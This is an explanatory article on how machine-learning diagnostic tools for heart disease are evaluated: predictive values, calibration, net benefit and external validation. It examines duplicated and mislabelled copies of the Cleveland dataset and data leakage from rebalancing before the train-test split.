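# Why machine-learning diagnostic tools for cardiovascular disease struggle to meet clinical performance standards

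## How a diagnostic tool for heart disease is judged

Cardiovascular diseases are disorders of the heart and blood vessels. They include coronary heart disease, which affects the vessels that supply the heart muscle, as well as stroke, damaged heart valves, heart defects present from birth, and blood clots in the legs and lungs. They caused about 19.8 million deaths in 2022, roughly 32% of the worldwide total, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Cardiovascular diseases (CVDs)* (2025). Many people have no symptoms before their first heart attack or stroke, so doctors have long wanted tools that find the disease earlier.

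A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives a rule from examples, in this case past patients, whereas older software followed rules written by a person. The program takes each patient's predictors (information such as age, blood pressure or cholesterol) and known diagnosis, and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known diagnoses. It can then produce a score for a new patient, usually a probability between 0 and 1. The predictors may be a dozen entries in a table or all the voltage readings in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The known diagnosis comes from a reference standard, the test or judgement treated as correct. For many heart conditions, the reference standard is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination of the heart.

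Diagnostic models estimate whether a disease is present now, and predictive models estimate whether an event will happen within a set time. The Wells score, which estimates whether a hospital patient has a blood clot in a deep vein, is diagnostic. *QRISK3*, which estimates a person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, is predictive. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a reporting guideline for reviews of such models, uses both as examples. Researchers can check a diagnosis within days by scanning the patient. To check a ten-year risk, they need ten years of records. They also need a group of patients, because a person with a 10% risk may or may not have a heart attack, and neither outcome shows whether the estimate was right.

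### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 50 of whom have heart disease, with a tool that flags patients likely to have it. The tool flags 45 of the 50 people with the disease and 95 of the 950 without it. All the common measures of performance come from these counts.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag: 855 of 950, again 90%.
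- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The tool flagged 140 people and 45 of them were ill, so the PPV is 32%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not have the disease: 855 of 860, or 99.4%.
- Accuracy is the share of all people whom the tool sorts correctly: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.

Sensitivity and specificity start from the truth about a patient, which nobody knows while the patient is sitting in the clinic. The predictive values start from the flag, which the doctor does have. For this reason Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV and NPV the more clinically relevant pair. But the predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease, and the formula makes the dependence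 explicit:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator of the positive predictive value is the share of all tested people who are ill and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are healthy but flagged. At a prevalence of 50%, the imaginary tool's positive predictive value is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. At a prevalence of 5%, it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%.

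| Per 1,000 people tested | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy and flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 450 | 855 |
| PPV | 90% | 32% |
| NPV | 90% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both columns describe the same tool used on different groups of people. Its accuracy is the same in both, which is one reason to distrust that measure. In the right-hand column, a tool that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate, which is better than the real tool. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026), a guide for cardiologists, gives the same warning about screening for rare conditions. The NPV of 99.4% can also mislead, because the tool still misses one in ten ill people and flagging nobody would already give an NPV of 95%.

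Viz HCM, a program that searches ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle thickens, shows how far the PPV can fall. *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports a test on 3,196 ECGs from three hospitals, 291 of them from patients with the disease. The program flagged 199 of the 291, a sensitivity of 68.4%, and wrongly flagged 25 of the other 2,905, a specificity of 99.1%. In the test, 89% of the flags were correct, but one patient in eleven had the disease, far more than in ordinary practice. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the PPV is 13.7%, or about six false flags for each true one. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, accepted this because it judged that follow-up tests carry little risk and that doctors otherwise find the disease hard to diagnose.

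### Scores, rankings and risks

Most flags are based on a score. Someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at or above which a doctor acts. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms, so a single pair of sensitivity and specificity figures describes the tool at only one threshold.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance across all cut-off settings. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. If 100 people with heart failure are each paired with someone who does not have it, a model with an AUC of 0.85 will, on average, give the higher score to the person with heart failure in 85 of the pairs. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

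The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would make even patients in great danger appear safe without changing the AUC. In their example from cancer medicine, the ADNEX model, which estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, yet 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied. They argue that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

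ADNEX lacked calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a model gives 100 people a 10% risk of a heart attack, about ten of them should have one. Calibration matters most where doctors act on a fixed number. If they offer a preventive drug to everyone whose ten-year risk is at least 10%, and a model assigns 12% to a group whose true risk is 8%, the whole group is offered the drug by mistake, even if the model ranks the population perfectly by risk. Basile and colleagues stress that cardiology has many such thresholds, for cholesterol-lowering drugs, blood thinners and implanted devices. They add that calibration can drift as treatments and patients change, so a good result on one test set may not hold in later years.

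### Testing on people the model has not seen

A flexible model can overfit, meaning it learns chance patterns in its training patients that do not hold in new ones. For example, if most of the heart patients in a small sample happened to visit the clinic on a Tuesday, the weekday will look like a useful predictor but will not help diagnose the next patient.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured how much a model's score is inflated when it is tested on the patients used to build it. They used the records of 20,207 patients from a trial in injury care, 3,089 of whom had died in hospital within 28 days. They built models to predict these deaths from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise. They drew 500 samples at each size, from 200 to 10,000 patients, and tested each model on the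 sample it was built from. A model built on all the records had an AUC of 0.815. In the small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average. The overestimate disappeared only in very large samples.

The usual remedy is internal validation, in which researchers test the model on patients held back from the same data source. A hospital might build a model on 800 of its patients and test it on another 200. Collins and colleagues advise against a single random split like this when data are scarce, because it leaves too few patients for both building and testing the model, and researchers may be tempted to repeat the split until they like the result. Collins and colleagues prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, in which researchers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, build a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and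 repeat until each group has been the test group once.

External validation tests a model on patients from other hospitals, places or times, such as patients at a clinic in another country or those who arrived five years later. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, describe internal validation as a check on reproducibility and overfitting, and external validation as a check on whether the model works in other settings. Basile and colleagues give an example that shows why internal validation cannot do both. A model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy trained at one specialist centre may learn quirks of that centre's scanner instead of signs of disease. The patients held back for internal testing went through the same scanner, so relying on those quirks would improve the model's score.

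Most published evidence comes from internal testing, on patients from the same source as the training data. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (Parizad, Hatwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and reviews from 2015 to 2025. More than 70% of the studies that used heart images reported an AUC above 0.90. However, only a small minority of all the studies tested their models externally, and most reported an AUC without checking calibration. Performance often fell when researchers tested models on patients from elsewhere or from a later period. A typical published AUC is therefore better read as a measure of how well a model performs on patients from the source it was trained on.

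The word "validated" can also make a tool sound more proven than it is. Collins and colleagues note that it often means only that someone has run a validation study, whatever the study found. They also expect performance to vary between countries and periods, so in their view nobody can prove a model valid once and for all.

### Why there is no single clinical standard

How good a tool has to be depends on what a doctor will do with its output. An emergency doctor who wants to send a patient with chest pain home needs a tool that misses almost no heart attacks. False alarms do less harm there, since those patients stay for further tests that they might have had anyway. The priorities are nearly reversed for a screening flag on a routine ECG. The patient came in for something else, and if the tool misses their disease, they are no worse off than without it, provided nobody takes the missing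 flag for an all-clear. But the tool can fail if it raises more false alarms than the echocardiography clinic can handle. With a ten-year risk score, the doctor and patient compare a number with a treatment threshold, so calibration matters most because the number itself has to be right.

Viz HCM missed 92 of 291 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, nearly a third. The FDA accepted that miss rate for a program that prompts extra follow-up, and the labelling warns doctors not to use the result to rule the disease out. The same miss rate would be too high for a test used to discharge patients from an emergency department.

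Statisticians have a way to put these trade-offs into one number. A decision threshold contains a judgement about harm. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. At 5% the doctor accepts nineteen, and at 40% only three for every two. Net benefit uses that exchange rate to subtract the false alarms from the true finds:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

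Here n is the number of people tested and t is the decision threshold. At 5% prevalence, the imaginary tool produces 45 true flags and 95 false ones per 1,000 people. At a threshold of 10%, the weight t / (1 − t) is one ninth and the net benefit is 0.045 − 0.095 / 9, or about 0.034. This is equivalent to finding 34 ill people per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging nobody scores zero and flagging everybody scores −0.056, so the tool beats both. If the follow-up is an invasive procedure and doctors would want a 40% risk before ordering it, the weight rises to two thirds and the net benefit drops to −0.018. The clinic would then do better not to use the tool, although its sensitivity, specificity and PPV have not changed. The tool's net benefit is zero at a threshold of about 32%, the same figure as its PPV.

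Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, as a decision curve, because doctors disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one true case. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixed floors such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the threshold that meets the floor changes with prevalence and specificity, which changes how many false alarms doctors must accept for each true case. The objection is sound as decision theory, but a hospital can agree on a floor in advance and audit it afterwards, which it can't do with a curve, and this matters a lot when a missed case can be fatal. Van Calster and colleagues want every study to report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities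 for people with and without the disease. The version they published a year later, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same list.

### Who sets the demands

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a tool. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, the strictest route, is for devices that could do serious harm. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 668 of them through the 510(k) route. Only 24% of the summaries gave a sensitivity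 and 6% a PPV, so a hospital could seldom tell from the public record how many false alarms to expect.

The FDA requires makers of programs of the same type as Viz HCM to test them on data from at least three sites that played no part in training, and to justify their performance goals based on the risks of the follow-up tests. It sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. Meanwhile, the field is growing quickly. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total at about 1,600 devices in September 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA has placed AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

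Permission to sell a tool is separate from a recommendation to use it, which comes from guideline bodies, the professional societies that tell doctors which tests and treatments to use. According to Parizad and colleagues, the European Society of Cardiology acknowledges AI risk prediction in its 2021 prevention guidelines but asks for rigorous external validation, transparency and regulatory oversight before doctors use it routinely.

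Insurers and public health systems decide whether to pay for the tool's use. They could demand better evidence than regulators do, but Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that in practice reimbursement follows FDA clearance, whether or not a device has improved patients' health. A company that already has clearance and reimbursement gains little from an expensive trial that might produce an unfavorable result.

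Clinicians decide whether to use a diagnostic tool, and they mostly decline. Collins and colleagues cite a count of more than 300 prediction models for cardiovascular disease and report that very few prediction models of any kind are in routine use. They blame small samples, overfitting, incomplete reporting and the lack of a clear link between a model's output and a decision a doctor has to make. Doctors can also trust a tool too much or too little. Basile and colleagues describe doctors who follow a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence, and doctors who reject a correct one because they cannot see how the program reached it.

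### Accuracy and patient benefit

An accurate flag helps a patient only if the doctor sees it and acts on it, a follow-up test confirms the disease, an effective treatment exists, and the patient takes it. Accuracy studies test whether the flag is correct, and old records are enough for that. The Viz HCM study enrolled no patients, and the FDA inferred the "probable" benefit cited in its decision from the program's ability to find cases.

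Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model may keep its discrimination and calibration after hospitals adopt it and still leave patients worse off, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model might predict poor survival after heart-valve surgery for a certain group. If surgeons then stopped operating on that group and its members died of their valve disease, the deaths would match the prediction, and a check of the model's accuracy alone would miss the harm.

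The direct test is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or clinics get the tool, and researchers then compare deaths, strokes, hospital admissions or quality of life. Such trials are rare. Lin and colleagues found randomised trial data in the public summaries of only six of the 691 devices they studied. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of any design among the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found them for 34 devices. Most of these studies (62%) were observational, and only three of the 34 devices had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would feel. Most of the rest measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute measure. Cardiovascular devices had registered trials more often than radiology devices did (12 of 126, against 3 of 1,059). These counts are probably somewhat low, because the team traced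 trials through the FDA's clearance summaries and an automated literature search, which can miss a trial that began after clearance. In their smaller and older set of devices, Lin and colleagues also found just three whose summaries reported patient outcomes.

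## The Cleveland heart disease data: models built on 303 patients

Much of the published work on machine learning for heart disease uses one small dataset of 303 patients. They came to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio in the 1980s for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination in which a doctor injects dye into the vessels that supply the heart and looks for narrow places. David Aha, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, added the dataset to the university's public collection in 1988, along with similar files from Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, California. *A systematic review of machine learning in heart disease prediction* (2025) lists the Cleveland dataset among the most frequently used in the field.

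According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), doctors recorded 76 attributes for each patient, but published studies use only 13 predictors and the diagnosis. A patient counts as ill if angiography showed a narrowing of more than 50% in any major vessel. Aha (1988) reports in *Heart Disease Databases* that 139 of the 303 patients were ill, a prevalence of 46%. The table is unusually tidy, with six empty cells and no exact duplicate rows, according to a check in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A student can download it for free and train a model on it in seconds, which largely explains its popularity.

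### The 1989 test at other hospitals

The doctors who collected the data tested their model more severely than most later researchers tested theirs. In *International application of a new probability algorithm*, Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989) used the 303 Cleveland patients to build a formula that weights each predictor, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of disease. They then applied it to patients having angiography in Budapest, Long Beach, and Zurich and Basel, and compared it with CADENZA, an older program that calculated the same probability from figures in published medical studies.

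The table combines their results with the accuracies in Aha's notes, where a patient counts as flagged when the predicted probability passes 50%. The last column, calculated from the prevalence, shows the accuracy a doctor would get by giving every patient in the group the more common diagnosis.

| Patient group | Patients | Prevalence | Average error in predicted risk | Accuracy | Accuracy of one diagnosis for all |
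|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 425 | 38% | 10% too high | 77% | 62% |
| Long Beach | 200 | 75% | 5% too high | 79% | 75% |
| Zurich and Basel | 143 | 84% | 7% too low | 81% | 84% |

The model becomes less useful down the table, even though its accuracy rises. In Budapest it beat the one-diagnosis rule by 15 points. In Switzerland, where its accuracy was highest, assuming that every patient was ill would have been slightly more accurate. With 143 patients, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model helped.

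Calibration was also worse outside Cleveland. The formula overestimated risk in Budapest and underestimated it in Switzerland, as can be expected of a formula fitted where 46% of patients were ill, since disease was less common in Budapest and more common in Switzerland. Prevalence does not explain why it also overestimated risk in Long Beach, where three quarters of the patients were ill, so those patients must have differed in some other way. CADENZA's estimates were further off than the formula's in Budapest (16% too high) and Long Beach (11% too high) but closer in Switzerland (2% too high). Its accuracy was 74% in Budapest, 77% in Long Beach and 81% in Switzerland.

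Detrano and colleagues concluded that such formulas are reliable and clinically useful for patients with chest pain and intermediate disease prevalence. The figures support both limits. The study included only candidates for angiography, so it offered no evidence about anyone else, and a probability can change a doctor's mind only when the diagnosis is in doubt.

### From 75% to 100% on the same patients

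The first machine-learning results on the Cleveland file were modest: Aha listed accuracies of 74.8%, 77.0% and 78.9%. Later results were generally higher. *Performance discrepancy mitigation in heart disease prediction for multisensory inter-datasets* (Hasan et al., 2024) lists dozens of published accuracies, which range from 60% to 98.5% for the Cleveland file. Random forest, a method in which many decision trees vote on the diagnosis, scored 77%, 83%, 89%, 91%, 95% and 98.5% in different studies. Hasan et al. themselves report 100% for some configurations of the heart datasets.

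The patients are the same 303 people throughout, so most of this spread has to come from how researchers prepared the data and chose the test patients. Chance alone accounts for a good deal of it. A common design trains on 80% of the file and tests on the remaining 61 patients. If a model gets a share p of n test patients right, the standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 85% measured on 61 patients has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 61), or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 76% to 94%. Most of the accuracies in the literature fall inside that interval.

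Selecting the best results then inflates the published figures. Suppose 20 teams each build a model with a true accuracy of 85% and test it on their own 61 patients. On average, the luckiest team will report about 93%, and its algorithm will rank first in the next paper's comparison table. Researchers would need about 1,200 test patients, four times the whole dataset, to estimate an accuracy of 85% to within two points either way. Cross-validation on all 303 patients narrows the interval to about four points either way, which is still wider than most of the reported differences between models.

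Some rankings depend on accuracy differences smaller than the effect of classifying one patient differently. *Gradient-Optimized Fuzzy Classifier* (2025) ranks a new method above two standard ones by 0.109 percentage points of accuracy. One patient changes accuracy by 1.6 points in a test set of 61, and by 0.33 points in the full set of 303.

In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, that had a reported accuracy of 96% on the Cleveland data. Their version reached 90%, and a logistic regression, the type of model Detrano used, reached 87%. The original study had kept a tenth of the data for testing, about 30 patients. If Wolfrath and colleagues did the same, the transformer classified 27 patients correctly and the logistic regression 26.

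### Copies of copies

Larger versions of the data circulate online, but many of their extra rows repeat the same patients. Pattabhi (2026) traced several of these versions row by row in *Typical Angina, Reversed*. Statlog (Heart), which many papers treat as a separate dataset of 270 patients, consists entirely of Cleveland patients. Siddhartha (2020), in *Heart Disease Dataset (Comprehensive)*, nevertheless pooled Statlog with the four hospital files and presented the resulting 1,190 rows as the largest heart disease dataset available for research. Users have warned in the comments since 2021 that 272 of the rows are duplicates. Hasan et al. removed the same number, leaving 918 patients.

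The 1,025-row file on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share datasets, is worse because Pattabhi found only 302 different patients in it, all from Cleveland, so each appears more than three times on average. People had downloaded it about 386,000 times by November 2026, more than any other copy that Pattabhi checked. *The Efficacy of Machine-Learning-Supported Smart System for Heart Disease Prediction* and Wolfrath and colleagues both wrongly describe it as data from four hospitals.

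When a researcher splits such a file at random, copies of the same patient's record end up in both the training and test sets. If a patient appears three times and 80% of the rows go to training, a copy in the test set has a 96% chance of having a duplicate in the training set. In the pooled file, where most repeated patients appear only twice, more than a third of the test rows would have one. A flexible model can then memorise a patient's diagnosis during training and repeat it in the test. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test patients reaches the model before the test.

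Jian, Li and colleagues (2024) unintentionally showed the size of the effect in *Feature elimination and stacking framework for accurate heart disease detection*. They dropped the six patients with missing values and copied the other 297 three times "to increase the size of the data set", then split the data 80 to 20, without changing the algorithms.

| Model | Accuracy on 297 patients | Accuracy on the same patients, three copies each |
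|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (a sequence of simple rules) | 78.3% | 93.3% |
| Random forest | 88.3% | 98.3% |
| Stacked model (combines both) | 92.7% | 99.3% |

Jian and colleagues recommended the stacked model for use in healthcare based on the last figure. They also trained models on the Cleveland data and tested them on the pooled 1,190-row file, which they called independent, and the random forest scored 99.0%. Nearly half of that file is Cleveland patients. Even if the model got all of those right, it would need about 98% on patients from the other hospitals, where Detrano's formula scored 77% to 81%. The overlap therefore cannot fully explain the 99.0% score, and the paper gives no other explanation.

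### Labels the wrong way round

The outcome column is also reversed in the 1,025-row file and in a 303-row Kaggle copy, so a 1 means no disease. Simmons (2021), in *Investigating Heart Disease Datasets and Building Predictive Models*, noticed the problem in a popular copy because younger people seemed to be at greater risk than older ones. *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, published in 2026, still reports 165 patients with heart disease and 138 without, nearly the reverse of the original counts. A model can learn reversed labels as easily as correct ones, so its accuracy does not reveal the error, but a hospital that relied on its predictions would treat healthy patients and discharge those with heart disease.

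Pattabhi's main finding is that the official documentation reverses the codes for chest pain, one of the strongest predictors in the file. The error dates from 1990 at the latest. The documentation gives code 1 as typical angina, the pressing pain on exertion that points to coronary disease, and code 4 as no symptoms. By those definitions, 73% of the patients without symptoms had heart disease, against 30% of those with typical angina, which contradicts basic cardiology. Pattabhi refitted a formula that Detrano's group had published in 1986, which predicts disease from age, sex and type of chest pain. In the original, each step away from typical angina cuts the odds of disease to about a third. The public file reproduces the published weights to two decimals only if the order of the chest-pain codes is reversed. In the raw records from the other three hospitals, at least 93% of patients with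 code 4 had all three classical features of angina.

Benchmark scores could not reveal the mistake, because logistic regression makes identical predictions under either set of names, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.91. The mistake does affect explanations of those predictions. Pattabhi sampled papers that discuss these data and use a popular method for explaining a model's predictions, and could read 124 of them. Of the 32 that state whether a type of chest pain points toward or away from heart disease, 25 get the direction wrong, and nine offer a medical reason for a pattern that comes from the labelling error. One, for example, asserts that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the four types". None of the 124 identifies the reversal. The sample comes from a single search, and an AI model did the initial coding of the papers, so the exact share with the error is uncertain.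 The evidence from the refitted formula and the raw records doesn't depend on this sample.

The names directly affect a language model that reads a patient's record as text. Pattabhi gave three small open models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain and asked whether the patient had coronary disease. With the wrong names, their AUCs were 0.12 to 0.33 lower than with the right ones, and one model did no better than guessing.

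### Training at one hospital, testing at another

Adding the files from the other hospitals enlarges the sample, but they describe different patients. In the public versions, 36% of the Budapest patients have heart disease, compared with 75% of those in Long Beach and 93% of the Swiss. All three files have many missing values, which the pooled file often records as zeros. One user counted 172 rows with a cholesterol level of zero, which no living person has, so the zero must mean that nobody recorded it. If these patients come mainly from a hospital where nearly everyone was ill, a model can improve its score by using the missing value to predict disease.

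Hasan et al. trained eight kinds of model on some of the hospital files and tested them on others, in 30 combinations. Without special preparation of the data, accuracy ranged from 7% to 91%. A model would score 7% on the Swiss file by classifying everyone as healthy, because only 8 of the 123 patients were. Some of the other low scores may come from a coding error. Hasan et al. list 165 ill patients at Cleveland, which matches the copy with the reversed outcome, but their Statlog file codes the outcome correctly. A model that learned the first file well would be wrong about most of the same people in the second. The accuracy range may therefore reflect this error as well as real differences between hospitals.

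The comparison by Wolfrath and colleagues is more informative. On patients from outside Cleveland, the transformer's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% and that of logistic regression from 87% to 74%. Logistic regression now had the higher AUC (0.80 against 0.77) and sensitivity (81% against 65%), though the transformer still had the higher specificity (79% against 64%). They concluded that the transformer had mostly fitted noise or local peculiarities of the Cleveland data.

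Their description of the outside patients is weak because it mentions the 1,025-row file, which contains no outside patients. But they had to fill in missing values, and that file has none, so they probably used the original hospital records. Their result also fits the 1989 study. At hospitals other than Cleveland, Detrano's formula and a logistic regression built 35 years later both classified between 74% and 81% of patients correctly.

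### What a better algorithm cannot fix

Doctors had referred every Cleveland patient for angiography, usually because something suggested coronary disease. This creates referral bias, because the data describe only people whom doctors chose to examine. With the chest-pain labels corrected, 30% of patients without symptoms had heart disease, compared with 18% of those whose pain was not typical of the heart. Pattabhi's likely explanation is that doctors send people without chest pain for angiography only when other findings worry them. A model trained on these patients would learn that having no chest pain is riskier than having harmless chest pain, which would be misleading for the general public.

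Lower prevalence outside the clinic would also reduce the PPV. For a model with 85% sensitivity and specificity, it would drop from 83% at Cleveland to 23% in a population where 5% of people are ill. The 23% figure assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may well not, because early disease in people who feel fine is harder to detect than the disease that brought patients to a specialist clinic. Tuning a model on the 303 patients cannot make up for the absence of people who were never referred.

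Another difficulty is that six of the 13 predictors require an exercise test or imaging. The other seven, which are age, sex, blood pressure, type of chest pain, two blood tests and a resting ECG, are cheap to collect. The exercise test records the highest heart rate, any pain, and two measures of how the ECG changes under effort. The last two predictors come from a thallium scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to show blood flow in the heart muscle, and from fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray that here shows how many major vessels contain calcium.

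A model that needs all 13 predictors can be used only after the patient has had most of the tests that an inexpensive tool should spare them. Dropping the expensive ones also loses useful information. When Jian and colleagues had an algorithm choose the five most useful predictors, it kept sex, type of chest pain, two exercise measurements and the fluoroscopy result. The pooled file leaves out the scan and the fluoroscopy because it includes only the 11 predictors all its sources share.

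### Datasets that nobody can trace

Despite its faults, the Cleveland file has a known origin, which some newer clinical datasets lack. It comes from a named hospital and a published study, and Aha passed on the doctors' request that anyone publishing results name the investigators responsible. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, by Gibson, White and colleagues, examined two large Kaggle datasets with undocumented sources, one on stroke and one on diabetes. It identified 124 published papers that had built prediction models on them. These findings do not concern coronary disease, though stroke is also a cardiovascular disease.

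The files contain thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real hospital data. The Queensland University of Technology, where the lead researchers work, reported that the datasets met none of nine essential criteria for documenting where data come from (QUT, 2026). Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes another Kaggle collection, this one of supposed stroke patients' faces, that includes Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney. A paper on detecting strokes in real time used this collection, and the journal has since added a warning to the paper.

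Some of the models appear to have moved beyond research. Retraction Watch reports that at least two have public websites and one is linked to a patent for a medical device. In other papers, researchers wrote that they would use their model at a hospital in Indonesia or were deploying it in a local heart clinic. Three papers, all in *Scientific Reports*, had been retracted by May 2026 because their authors could not show where the data came from, and in July QUT put the total at seven. Kaggle says the files break none of its rules and are meant for benchmarking, not as evidence for medical decisions.

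A small share of the 124 papers have been retracted, and 86 review articles have already cited papers from that group. Gibson told The Medical Republic that the team is now studying how many other prediction models use data of unknown origin (*AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 2026).

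## A model with 99% accuracy that fell to 80% when its test was corrected

A large dataset with a documented source can still produce a misleading score. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) is an annual health survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 2021 survey has about a thousand times as many usable records as the Cleveland file. In *Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, Iacobescu, Marina and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model on it to predict heart disease. Their best model had an AUC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 99.06%, compared with accuracies of 79% to 92% in the earlier studies they listed. They called the result a new benchmark and suggested that healthcare systems use the model to find heart disease earlier.

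The team started with 438,693 respondents, kept 18 attributes such as age, weight, smoking and diabetes, and dropped people with missing answers or implausible heights and weights. That left 306,939 people, of whom 24,803 (8.1%) had heart disease.

The best-performing method was k-nearest neighbours, which stores the data of all the training patients instead of fitting a formula. It measures how far a new patient is from each of them across all the predictors, then predicts a diagnosis from those of the k closest patients, in this case two.

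### How blends of test patients got into the training data

When 92% of people are healthy, a model can keep its training errors low by neglecting the ill ones. Researchers often respond by rebalancing the data, and Iacobescu and colleagues used a method called SMOTE–ENN. Its first half, the synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE), creates artificial ill patients. It takes a real ill patient x_i, picks another ill patient with similar values, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them:

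x_new = x_i + λ(x_neighbour − x_i), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

Suppose one patient weighs 80 kg with a body mass index of 28, and the other weighs 100 kg with an index of 32. With λ = 0.25, the artificial patient weighs 85 kg and has an index of 29. The program labels this patient as ill.

This is a legitimate way to enlarge a training set, but the 2024 paper describes rebalancing the whole dataset and then scaling the predictors before setting aside 30% of the rows for testing. If the 80 kg patient ends up in the test set and the blend in the training set, the model has trained on a near-copy of a test patient, labelled with the same diagnosis. The blend is a quarter as far from that patient as the real neighbour is.

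Based on the published counts, SMOTE had to create about 257,000 artificial patients to balance the classes, or ten for each real ill patient. On average, seven of the ten would go to the training set. The smallest of seven random values of λ averages one eighth, so a typical ill person in the test set had a blend in the training data only about an eighth of the way toward another ill person. A model that looks up the two closest records is well suited to finding that blend.

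Rebalancing also changed the test set. The rebalanced file had 472,485 rows, at least 251,756 of them artificial, so more than half of the test records did not come from real survey respondents. Many predictors were categories coded as whole numbers, such as 0 for female and 1 for male. If the software did not round the blended values, some artificial patients had a sex value such as 0.4, and a model could have identified them as ill from that alone.

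The other half of the method, edited nearest neighbours (ENN), deletes rows whose closest neighbours mostly have the opposite diagnosis. It removed 86,210 healthy people, three in ten. They were the ones who most resembled heart patients, so they were the most likely to cause false alarms. They were missing from the test set too, because the deletion came before the data was split into training and test sets. ENN removes the kind of row that a nearest-neighbour model gets wrong, which probably gave the winning model a further advantage.

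### The re-analysis

In January 2026, Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues rebuilt the analysis from the same survey in three ways (*Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*). They first copied the original order of steps. Then they split the data before rebalancing and applied SMOTE–ENN only to the training part. Finally, they replaced SMOTE–ENN with undersampling, which balances the training data by randomly discarding records of healthy people, without creating artificial patients. The table gives the accuracy of each version.

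| Algorithm | Original paper | Rebuilt, rebalanced before the split | Rebalanced after the split | Undersampled after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94% | 95% | 84% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 85% | 68% | 76% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99% | 92% | 77% | 66% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 95% | 87% | 74% |

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark about telephone customers, says that studies of this error tend to confuse the timing of rebalancing with the method used. In the table, which separates the two, moving the same procedure to after the split lowered the four algorithms' scores by 8 to 17 points, so the timing matters a great deal.

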